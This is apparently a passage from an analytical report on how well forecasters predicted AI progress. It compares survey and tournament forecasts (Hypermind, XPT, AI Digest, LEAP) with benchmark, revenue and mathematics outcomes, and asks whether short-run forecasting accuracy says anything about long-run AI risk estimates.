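A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 2% has about −3.9 and 98% about +3.9. If AI gains the same amount of log-odds every year, its score follows an S-curve. Near the bottom of the curve, each year's gain multiplies the score by roughly the same factor, which is Todd's point about doubling.

FrontierMath shows how much the choice can matter. The best score was 2.0% when the AI Digest survey opened in late 2024 and 40.7% a year later. In points, that is a step of 38.7, and another step of the same size predicts about 79% for the end of 2026. In log-odds, the score went from −3.89 to −0.38, a step of 3.52. Another such step leads to 3.14, and turning that back into a score gives

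1 ÷ (1 + e^−3.14) ≈ 96%.

AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The straight line would have reached about 70% by the end of that month, and the S-curve about 91%.

This example is much less impressive than it looks, because it uses only two scores and a curve picked in hindsight. The result also depends on the starting score. If we start from the score of about 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, the log-odds method predicts only 60% for the end of 2026, hardly better than the 57% from a straight line.

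The scores may not be comparable either. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing and the 40.7% from Epoch AI's, in which o3 scored no more than about 18.7%. Epoch AI also added a harder fourth tier of problems in the summer of 2025, so later scores can be compared with earlier ones only if they cover the same problems.

The same calculation gives mixed results for the two Hypermind benchmarks. For MMLU, the starting score is 44%, the 2021 figure from Piper's *Language models surprised us*.

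| Benchmark | Two earlier scores | Same step in points | Same step in log-odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, 40.7% | 79% | 96% | 94% by September 2026 |
| MMLU | 44%, 67.5% | 91% | 85% | 86.4% in June 2023 |
| MATH | 6.9%, 50.3% | 94% | 93% | 69.6% in June 2023 |

Log-odds extrapolation was more accurate than a straight line on FrontierMath and MMLU, but both methods' forecasts for MATH were far too high. The MMLU row also shows that a straight line can predict too much progress once scores are high.

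The Hypermind crowd got the shape of progress on MATH about right but badly underestimated its speed, so misreading the curve doesn't explain the original miss. The crowd expected scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% over four years, which follow the lower half of an S-curve. In log-odds, those forecasts rise by between 0.5 and 0.9 at each step, while the real score rose by 2.6 in the first ten months.

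S-curves can also mislead people who know about them. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents argued that scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon approach 90%. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The S-curve formula sets the ceiling at a perfect score, but faulty questions can lower it. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the many models it had tested.

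In her January forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted a score of about 80% on FrontierMath's original three tiers by the end of 2026. She started from an estimate of about 85%, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, and lowered it because she thought progress would probably slow near the top. If the index already allowed for that slowdown, she counted it twice.

This is still one of the easiest causes to fix. A forecaster can plot past scores in points and in log-odds, see whether the predictions differ, and check which method has worked better on similar tests. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025.

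### Expecting fast progress to slow down

Todd's other mistake was to underestimate how fast AI would improve. Progress had been faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but progress stayed on the faster one. Forecasting the midpoint is reasonable for someone who is unsure which trend will hold, and the resulting misses count as one surprise rather than several because they share a cause.

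Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026 when she forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task takes a human expert if AI can complete it about half the time. The longest time horizon was then about five hours. In Planned Obsolescence she later worked out what different past trends would have implied:

| Period used for the trend | Time to double | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
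|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had started from the slow trend's estimate and raised it a little, to a median of 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. She concluded that she would probably have done better using only the previous year's trend.

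Many XPT participants expected a slowdown for more general reasons. One team contrasted members who projected recent trends forward with those who took "the long view", in which AI had often disappointed optimists. Other teams thought that the methods of the day were a dead end, or distrusted AI enthusiasts because of their poor forecasting record, as Hadshar reports. One team did warn that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", but that didn't lead them to change their forecasts enough to remove the problem. (These arguments were about advanced AI and its dangers, so they are only indirect evidence about the benchmark questions.)

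The spending forecasts show most clearly that forecasters expected a slowdown. Hadshar says in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the low forecasts for the most expensive training run mostly came from multiplying the current cost by a modest factor. Participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that recent growth couldn't last. Higher forecasts started from what a large company could afford.

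The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years. Research available at the time suggested that it had recently been doubling about every six months. No one should have expected that pace to last until 2050, since spending would soon have exceeded the world's entire income. But the forecasters needed a strong reason to expect growth to slow so abruptly and so soon.

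This affects forecasts of capability too, because AI developers have improved their models partly by spending more on training. In 2020 Cotra built a model of when the computing power needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would become affordable. Her median date was 2050. With the superforecasters' figures in place of hers, the model implies a date of around 2090. Their figure for spending growth accounts for more of that difference than any of their other figures.

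Scoring can correct forecasters' habit of expecting slowdowns, since forecasts of spending and time horizons resolve within a year or two. But forecasters shouldn't conclude that the latest trend always continues. In the AI Digest survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made after o3 was about 10% too high. Epoch AI's analyst, who wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, also thinks he gave o3 too much weight.

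### Treating a hard benchmark as a distant one

The AI Digest respondents did worst on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, but AI reached 82%. Epoch AI read the respondents' written reasons and found that many hadn't extended the past trend, and had said the tasks were very hard without explaining why that implied a particular score.

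A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how soon AI will do it. High scores on the MATH benchmark seemed far off partly because computer science undergraduates had scored as low as 40%, but those students had one hour for twenty problems and had to do every calculation by hand. One reader who downloaded the problems thought many required little more than putting numbers into a known formula. FrontierMath is also less uniformly difficult than it sounds. About a quarter of its problems are at undergraduate level, and an AI can sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument without a proof.

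Todd made a version of this mistake with unsolved mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems by the end of 2027, but AI solved one of them in November 2026. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. More than a thousand AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median forecast was about 2054.

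Forecasters can count how often scores rose quickly on earlier benchmarks that looked just as hard, rather than rely on their impression of a benchmark's difficulty. One reader of Steinhardt's results mentioned LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. MATH went from 6.9% to 50.3% in about the same time. LAMBADA may be unrepresentative, and a fair count would include benchmarks that stayed hard for years. But even one precedent was a reason to give a jump on MATH more than a negligible chance.

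The underestimate on Cybench was avoidable, at least in the sense that some forecasters didn't make it. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, expected too much progress on nearly all of its benchmarks, with FrontierMath the main exception.

### Doubting that companies would report results

Many respondents also gave low Cybench forecasts because they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would attract scrutiny by suggesting that a model could carry out cyberattacks. This was reasonable, because the question was about the best reported score and unpublished results wouldn't count. But the 82% score appears to have come from Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up.

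Respondents may have had the same worry when they forecast OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. If so, it can't have been the main reason they gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for biological and similar weapons. The company had the same motive to play down cybersecurity and autonomy risks, yet the median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both ratings did rise.

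In the XPT, secrecy made some forecasts lower when it should have made them higher. One argument the tournament's full report lists for a low estimate of the largest training run's cost is that the most expensive experiments might never become public. But Hadshar points out that the question counted unreleased models. Cotra thought the largest secret runs cost two to eight times as much as the largest published ones, which was a reason to raise the forecast.

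A forecaster who expects companies to hide results should record that expectation separately from her forecast of what AI can do. Suppose she thinks AI will score 80% on a test if a leading company reports its result and 50% if none does, and considers both equally likely. Her average forecast is 65%. If the score turns out to be 80%, nobody could tell from the 65% alone whether she misjudged the AI's ability or the chance that a company would report. If she records both scores and the chance of a report, she can find out over several questions which of the three tends to be wrong. Testing by outside organisations also makes it matter less whether companies are willing to report.

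### Missing technical knowledge

Some forecasts were too low because the forecasters didn't know enough. Hadshar found that some XPT participants used computer hardware data so old that they predicted future prices above the prices at the time. OSWorld tests whether AI can operate a computer, and AI can do many of its tasks without looking at the screen. Few people seem to have realised this, and the more pessimistic AI Digest respondents thought progress on the benchmark would require AI to get much better at interpreting images.

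Knowing how current AI systems work evidently doesn't tell people how quickly the next ones will arrive. Knowledge helped in the XPT, but even the domain experts' forecasts were too low. Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, expected less progress on it than the Hypermind crowd did. Most AI Digest respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but their forecast for Cybench was still wrong.

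Organisers can fix the simplest information gaps by giving everyone the latest scores and spending figures before they forecast. The AI Digest survey updated its reference scores several weeks after it opened, and some respondents were still reasoning from a SWE-Bench score of 55% when o3 had reached about 72%. But showing the current score may tempt uninformed people to stay close to it, which one participant suspected had happened on Hypermind. A graph of how the score has changed would probably be more useful than the latest number alone.

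### Entry tools that narrowed the forecasts

Hypermind's entry tool limited how wide a forecaster's distribution could be. This can be fixed by letting people enter any distribution they like, and several later tournaments and surveys have come close to that. But the limit can't explain much of the underestimate. It didn't force anyone to centre a forecast on 12.7%, and someone who thought a score of 50% was quite possible could have moved the whole curve upwards.

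XPT participants entered their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, so they could make their ranges as wide as they wanted, but their forecasts were also too low. In the AI Digest survey, respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable ranges, but these results suggest that many people can express their uncertainty fairly well if the form allows it.

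### Changes that past data did not contain

Even with all of these remedies, forecasters would not have predicted Minerva's score on MATH. The best published score had stayed at about 7% until then, so a line through the earlier scores is flat whether they are plotted in percentage points or log-odds. According to Piper, the Minerva paper mentions an earlier, unpublished score of about 20%, which forecasters could not have seen. The o3 announcement was similar, since it came less than two months after FrontierMath's release and raised the best score on that benchmark from 2% to about 24% in one step.

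Forecasters can allow for jumps without knowing when they will come. Suppose the top score on a benchmark is 7%. In most years such a score rises to about 12%, but one year in five somebody finds a new method and it reaches 50%. A good forecaster's median will be close to 12%, which will be far too low in a year with a jump. That miss isn't a sign of bias if her 90th percentile was near 50%. The Hypermind crowd's mistake on MATH was to treat even a score of 20% as extremely unlikely.

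Forecasters can estimate from past scores how often jumps happen, but only slowly. If a benchmark has a one in five chance of a jump each year, a forecaster who follows it for four years has a 41% chance of seeing none. Following many benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because their jumps are often correlated. A record score can't fall, so any sudden change in it will be upwards. Forecasters therefore have a reason to leave more room above the median than below it, even if they have never underestimated progress.

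Many misses combine an avoidable error with a real change of trend. The AI Digest survey asked respondents to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $21.8 billion, so the old data explain roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents expected it to double or triple.

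Better data and habits would therefore have made many forecasts more accurate, but some large misses would have remained. A funder whose plan would fail after a sudden jump needs to ask forecasters for their 90th or 95th percentile as well as their median. Adding a fixed correction to the median would make it too high in most ordinary years and could still leave it far too low in the year of the jump.

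## Whether forecasters corrected themselves after 2023

Some forecasts made after 2023 were more accurate than those in the Hypermind contest and the XPT, as one would expect if forecasters learn from being scored. In a survey about 2025, the median forecasts for two benchmarks were almost exactly right. But by the autumn of 2026, AI was again years ahead of what most experts and superforecasters had expected, especially in mathematics.

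Smaller errors don't prove that forecasters have learned, either, because a survey may have reached different people. Suppose sceptics always forecast a score of 20%, enthusiasts always forecast 40%, and the score is always 40%. If a survey reaches only sceptics one year and only enthusiasts the next, its error will fall to zero although nobody has changed their mind. To find out whether forecasters learn, organisers have to ask the same people comparable questions more than once, and few have done so.

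### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest survey is the best evidence that forecasts improved. Epoch AI compared the 421 respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
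| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR. An AI scores 0 if it does no better than the code it was given and 1 if it matches human experts. The outcome is a little uncertain because it comes from a Google model tested on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer Anthropic or OpenAI models might have scored higher.

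In the last column, 100% is a perfect forecast and anything lower is an underestimate. On the same measure, the Hypermind crowd's first forecasts were 13% for MATH and 56% for MMLU, and its second-year forecasts were 72% and 26%. Four of the five AI Digest benchmark forecasts were closer to 100% than any of these, though two were only slightly closer. Both groups forecast about a year ahead, so a shorter horizon doesn't explain the difference.

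But the two groups were very different. AI Digest found its respondents mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four in five had five years of it or less. Nine in ten respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2040, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They already expected fast progress before forecasting. Hypermind's regulars were generalists, and nothing suggests that many of them also answered AI Digest's survey.

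Later respondents also knew more than earlier ones, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The nearly perfect FrontierMath median combines early answers that were too low with later ones that were slightly too high.

Respondents who expected faster progress in general were not more accurate. Those who thought machines would outperform people at everything before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the other respondents, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

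Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, and they overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### The institute's expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, a survey that could eventually test whether forecasters correct themselves. The institute questions the same people about AI every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. Earlier surveys of AI researchers mostly took a new sample each time.

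The panel consists of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., as it had for the XPT, and also recruited more than a thousand members of the public who had worked hard in its earlier studies. Experts typically spent 44 minutes on a survey and superforecasters 90. Panellists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on most numerical questions. The institute pays them under proper scoring rules when the outcomes are known soon enough.

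LEAP's experts probably represent their professions better than the XPT's did. The institute invited people from lists of highly cited authors, conference papers and company staff, then weighted the answers to correct for who had replied. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, but giving their answers less weight barely changed the results.

The first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked for the best score on FrontierMath's original three tiers:

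| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public's median | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Best score | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 | |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts.

LEAP's experts only mildly underestimated the 2025 score. Their typical 75th percentile was 41.3%, so they gave roughly a 26% chance to a score as high as the actual one. The XPT's experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes of the Forecasting Research Institute's four headline AI questions. LEAP's experts were about as surprised by this measure, although they were forecasting only half a year ahead rather than two or three years.

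The longer-range forecasts were far too low. The typical 75th percentile for the end of 2027 was 70%, which AI passed more than a year early. By September 2026, AI had reached 94%, slightly above even the typical 75th percentile for the end of 2030 (93%). Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030.

Two other groups forecast the same end-of-2025 score. AI Digest's respondents predicted 40%, and about half a year later LEAP's experts predicted 31%. Because these were different groups, the lower forecast doesn't show that forecasters got worse as they learned more. LEAP had probably reached less enthusiastic people. It had also shown them a starting score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, while many AI Digest respondents had seen OpenAI's figure of 24%.

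The third crowd had only 15 people when its median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, far too high. The last Metaculus estimate, from 22 people, was 42.4%, but they could revise their answers until the final day, so it may show only that they followed the news. Early forecasts of the same number ranged from 31% to 65.7% depending on whom the organisers asked. That range is wider than most of the errors people cite as evidence that forecasters did or didn't learn.

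### Coding and longer tasks

LEAP's experts did even worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of problems from programming contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. AI had already reached 33% when the institute published these forecasts, and the institute concluded that the experts were badly underestimating progress. Todd, who compared the panel's forecasts with results in October 2026, reports a best score of 53% at the end of 2025. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, which was well above most of the panel's but less than half the score AI had reached by the end of 2025.

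Todd, who was on the panel, describes his FrontierMath forecasts as more bullish than most. His 97% for 2030 was. But his 32% for the end of 2026 is lower than 43%, the midpoint between the experts' medians for 2025 and 2027, so it isn't clear that he was more bullish than the panel in the short run.

By the spring of 2026, everyone on the panel could have known about these misses. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon at the end of the year, measured by the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time rather than half. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

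On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result had already reached the public's forecast for December and had nearly reached the other two groups' forecasts.

The experts' figure implies a particular rate of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes

log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings.

With 255 days left in the year, the length of task AI could complete had to double about every 216 days. That is almost the same as the slow trend from 2019 to 2025, when METR found that the length of task AI completes half the time doubled every 212 days. At the faster pace since 2024, it would have reached about 6.7 hours by December. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

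So the typical panellist still seems to have been using the slow trend, or expecting a return to it, more than two years after progress had sped up. For later years, they expected progress even slower than that trend. The median expert thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, even the slow trend reaches eight hours in September 2027, and starting from the Mythos result, it does so in February 2027. Superforecasters predicted 2028, which is closer to the trends, while the public predicted 2037.

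Panellists had recently seen AI pass their forecasts on two benchmarks years early, so they needed a good reason to expect a sharp slowdown in a third measure, even though they did not have to believe the trend would continue.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters also repeatedly underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd suspects that his own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of the year, was too high.

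The panel's forecasts of AI use at work were closer. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd they were right. LEAP's job forecasts are for 2027 and 2030, so they can't be checked yet. Its panellists generally expected no significant loss of blue-collar or service jobs by either year. For white-collar jobs, the median expert predicted 2% growth between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

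These successes deserve some credit, but they were easier to achieve because the economy rarely changes much within a year or two. Anyone who expects little change will usually be right about it. The same expectation produced the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. A funder has some reason to keep consulting these panels about when AI will disrupt the job market, but much less reason to consult them about what AI systems will be able to do.

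### Mathematics

Forecasts were worst for unsolved problems. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.

LEAP asked a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The other groups largely agreed.

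Panellists with low forecasts argued that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, and that winning a school olympiad had little to do with problems that can take up a mathematician's whole career. Many thought AI would need an entirely new design before it could have the ideas needed to solve them. Panellists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. It later emerged that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow.

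In September 2026, about twenty months after that statement, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. That summer, the best forecasters had put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Problem during 2026 at 5%, the figure Alexander mentions.

Forecasters had in fact been moving in the right direction. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, each forecast implies a yearly figure:

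| Forecast | Who made it | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% by about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2% |
| 10% by the end of 2027 | LEAP's experts, late summer 2025 | 4% |
| 5% by the end of 2026 | Top forecasters, summer 2026 | 10% |

The implied chance roughly doubled each time. The comparison is crude because the three groups were different and LEAP's question also counted substantial help from AI. But it suggests that forecasters as a whole noticed AI's progress in mathematics but adjusted too slowly. By the summer of 2026, AI had improved enormously on FrontierMath, so 5% looks hard to defend even without hindsight.

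The prize rules make LEAP's forecasts harder to score. At least two years must pass between publishing a solution and receiving the prize, and the one previous award took more than seven. According to Todd, formally validating OpenAI's solution could take several years. Many panellists said such delays made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, however good AI became. If the question requires an award, a solution published in September 2026 can't count by the end of 2027, and the experts' 10% will earn an excellent score. A funder who looked only at that score would conclude that the panel had judged AI's mathematical ability well.

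### The dates that the panel gave in June 2026

The June 2026 publication also gives the panel's dates for artificial general intelligence, which it defines more precisely than most surveys do. A commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost no more than five times what the human labour would. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists.

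The median expert's date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' probability that it arrives by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057.

These dates don't show that anyone's timeline moved, despite the publication's title, because the publication gives no earlier answers to the same question. The nearest comparison is with surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that their median date fell from 2061 in Grace's first survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. LEAP's experts gave 2050 three years later, for a milestone that leaves out physical work and so ought to come sooner. That doesn't mean experts became more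 sceptical after 2023, because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, and the two questions differ in other ways.

The review also raises the possibility that people habitually place such AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whatever the date. The panel's medians were 21 and 24 years away.

LEAP's first survey gave panellists three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panellists would choose each one in 2030. The experts' average for "rapid progress" was 23%, a well-known figure that is also easy to misread as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute first described it as a 23% chance, then revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain of moderate progress could still answer 23% for rapid progress because they expect some of their colleagues to disagree.

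### The same people at two dates

LEAP did put one question to the same people twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked how much AI would have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, and separately matched members of the public:

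| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered both times, so a change in who responded can't explain the rise. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between them. Most individuals hardly moved, though. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. No one can say yet whether the new answers are more accurate, because the question is about 2040. The superforecasters may have learned from AI's progress, or read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them.

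Superforecasters are no longer much more sceptical than experts on questions about capability. In the XPT, they gave the four headline outcomes less than half the probability that experts did. Three years later the two groups agreed closely about FrontierMath, and in the spring of 2026 superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on 69% of the forecasts about AI progress in LEAP's first three surveys, although superforecasters usually gave the lower forecasts where the groups differed.

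Superforecasters probably learned from their mistakes in the XPT to some extent, and their error on the end-of-2025 FrontierMath question was much smaller than their XPT average. But the gap between superforecasters and experts could also have closed because the two projects had different kinds of experts. Many of the XPT's experts had volunteered because they worried about AI, and LEAP's more ordinary experts may expect less of it. Good Judgment supplied superforecasters for both projects, so some people may have answered both, but comparing the two panels' medians doesn't show how any individual's forecasts changed.

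A few individuals have published enough forecasts to be tracked individually. Todd's 6-hour forecast supports his claim to have improved, although he graded himself and chose which forecasts to discuss. Cotra's record is less encouraging, because she was too high on nearly all of AI Digest's benchmarks for 2025 and then too low in her predictions for 2026. Lowering her forecasts in response to the 2025 results would have been the wrong correction for 2026.

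de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind about AI as a forecaster. In 2025 he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he had doubted that they were the right tool. A year later he wrote that they were close, after the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and strong results in a Metaculus contest. (He works with a company that makes such systems.) This was an honest correction, but he made it once the results were in. A funder needs forecasters who also change what they predict next.

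The evidence that errors on capability questions have shrunk is fairly good for forecasts about a year ahead and poor for longer ones. AI Digest's respondents predicted most 2025 benchmark results well, but they were enthusiasts. A funder would more likely consult experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts for FrontierMath were only mildly wrong for the end of 2025 but off by years for 2027 and 2030.

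Researchers can settle part of this when more LEAP questions resolve, by comparing each panellist's errors for one year with their errors for the next. Some questions will also test whether panellists have merely learned to give higher numbers. In 2025 experts predicted that driverless cars would provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.27% in late 2024, while superforecasters predicted 2%. If the superforecasters' lower forecast turns out to be right, panellists who responded to FrontierMath by raising all their AI forecasts will do worse than those who raised only their mathematics forecasts.

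## Whether accuracy on short questions bears on long-run risk and strategy

A funder choosing between safety programmes has little direct use for a forecast of AI's score on FrontierMath. But critics and defenders of crowd forecasts both treat accuracy on such questions as a sign of whose judgement to trust about how dangerous AI is and which programmes would reduce the danger.

A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run questions that can stand in for long-run outcomes. Karger and Tetlock helped to run the XPT anyway, partly to find out whether short-run accuracy is associated with particular views about risk.

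### The XPT's estimates of extinction from AI

The median AI expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report these figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and add that the two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, the median date for AI winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Both dates were too late, but the five-year gap between them doesn't obviously lead to the eightfold gap in the groups' extinction forecasts.

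Nobody will ever be able to score the extinction forecasts well. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives until 2100, the superforecasters will have given a 99.62% chance to AI not causing extinction and the experts 97%, which favours the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1.

A funder could instead borrow the weights from the Olympiad medal, which were 0.79 for the experts and 0.21 for the superforecasters. The blended estimate of extinction from AI would rise from 1.7% with equal weights to

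0.21 × 0.38% + 0.79 × 3% ≈ 2.4%.

This is only worth doing if being right about the Olympiad makes a group more likely to be right about extinction.

The estimates may also depend on the answer format. When the institute asked members of the public to give extinction risks as odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. The effect is probably much smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. But even a thousandfold difference would be far larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

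### What the missing correlation can and cannot exclude

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a problem for anyone who cites a good forecasting record in support of a risk estimate. Neither defenders nor critics of superforecasters can say that the most accurate participants thought the danger was small, or that they were the most worried.

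But a result like this doesn't rule out a relationship between accuracy and risk estimates. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 2 ÷ √169 ≈ 0.15 in either direction, so a weak relationship could easily go undetected. A stronger one could too, because participants' scores are a noisy measure of their skill. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. The measured correlation with risk estimates would then be half the true correlation between skill and those estimates (the square root of a quarter), so a true correlation of 0.3 would look like 0.15. The quarter is an invented figure, but luck must have played a large part in scores from 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen.

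The overall score also combines questions on different subjects. Someone who expected fast progress in every technology would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones. The XPT's experts did better than superforecasters on the headline AI questions and gave higher estimates of AI risk, so accuracy on AI questions alone might correlate with higher risk estimates. But that comparison involves only two groups, and many of the experts were probably worried about AI before they signed up.

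Even a precisely measured correlation of zero between forecasters' skill on short questions and the size of their long-run risk estimates wouldn't show that skill doesn't carry over. Suppose the true risk is 3%. The most skilled forecasters give answers between 2% and 4%, while half of the least skilled say 0.3% and the other half say 30%. On a log scale, both groups' answers centre on about 3%, so skill has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the most skilled forecasters are much closer to the truth. To look for this pattern, researchers would have to check whether participants who are accurate on short questions agree with one another about long-run risk more than inaccurate ones do. Even if they do, they might share the same mistake.

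A little evidence suggests that people can forecast decades ahead with some skill. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts on world politics beat simple base rates on at least some types of question when forecasting 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. Those questions were about things that change slowly, whereas people who fear AI expect fast change.

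### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI risk

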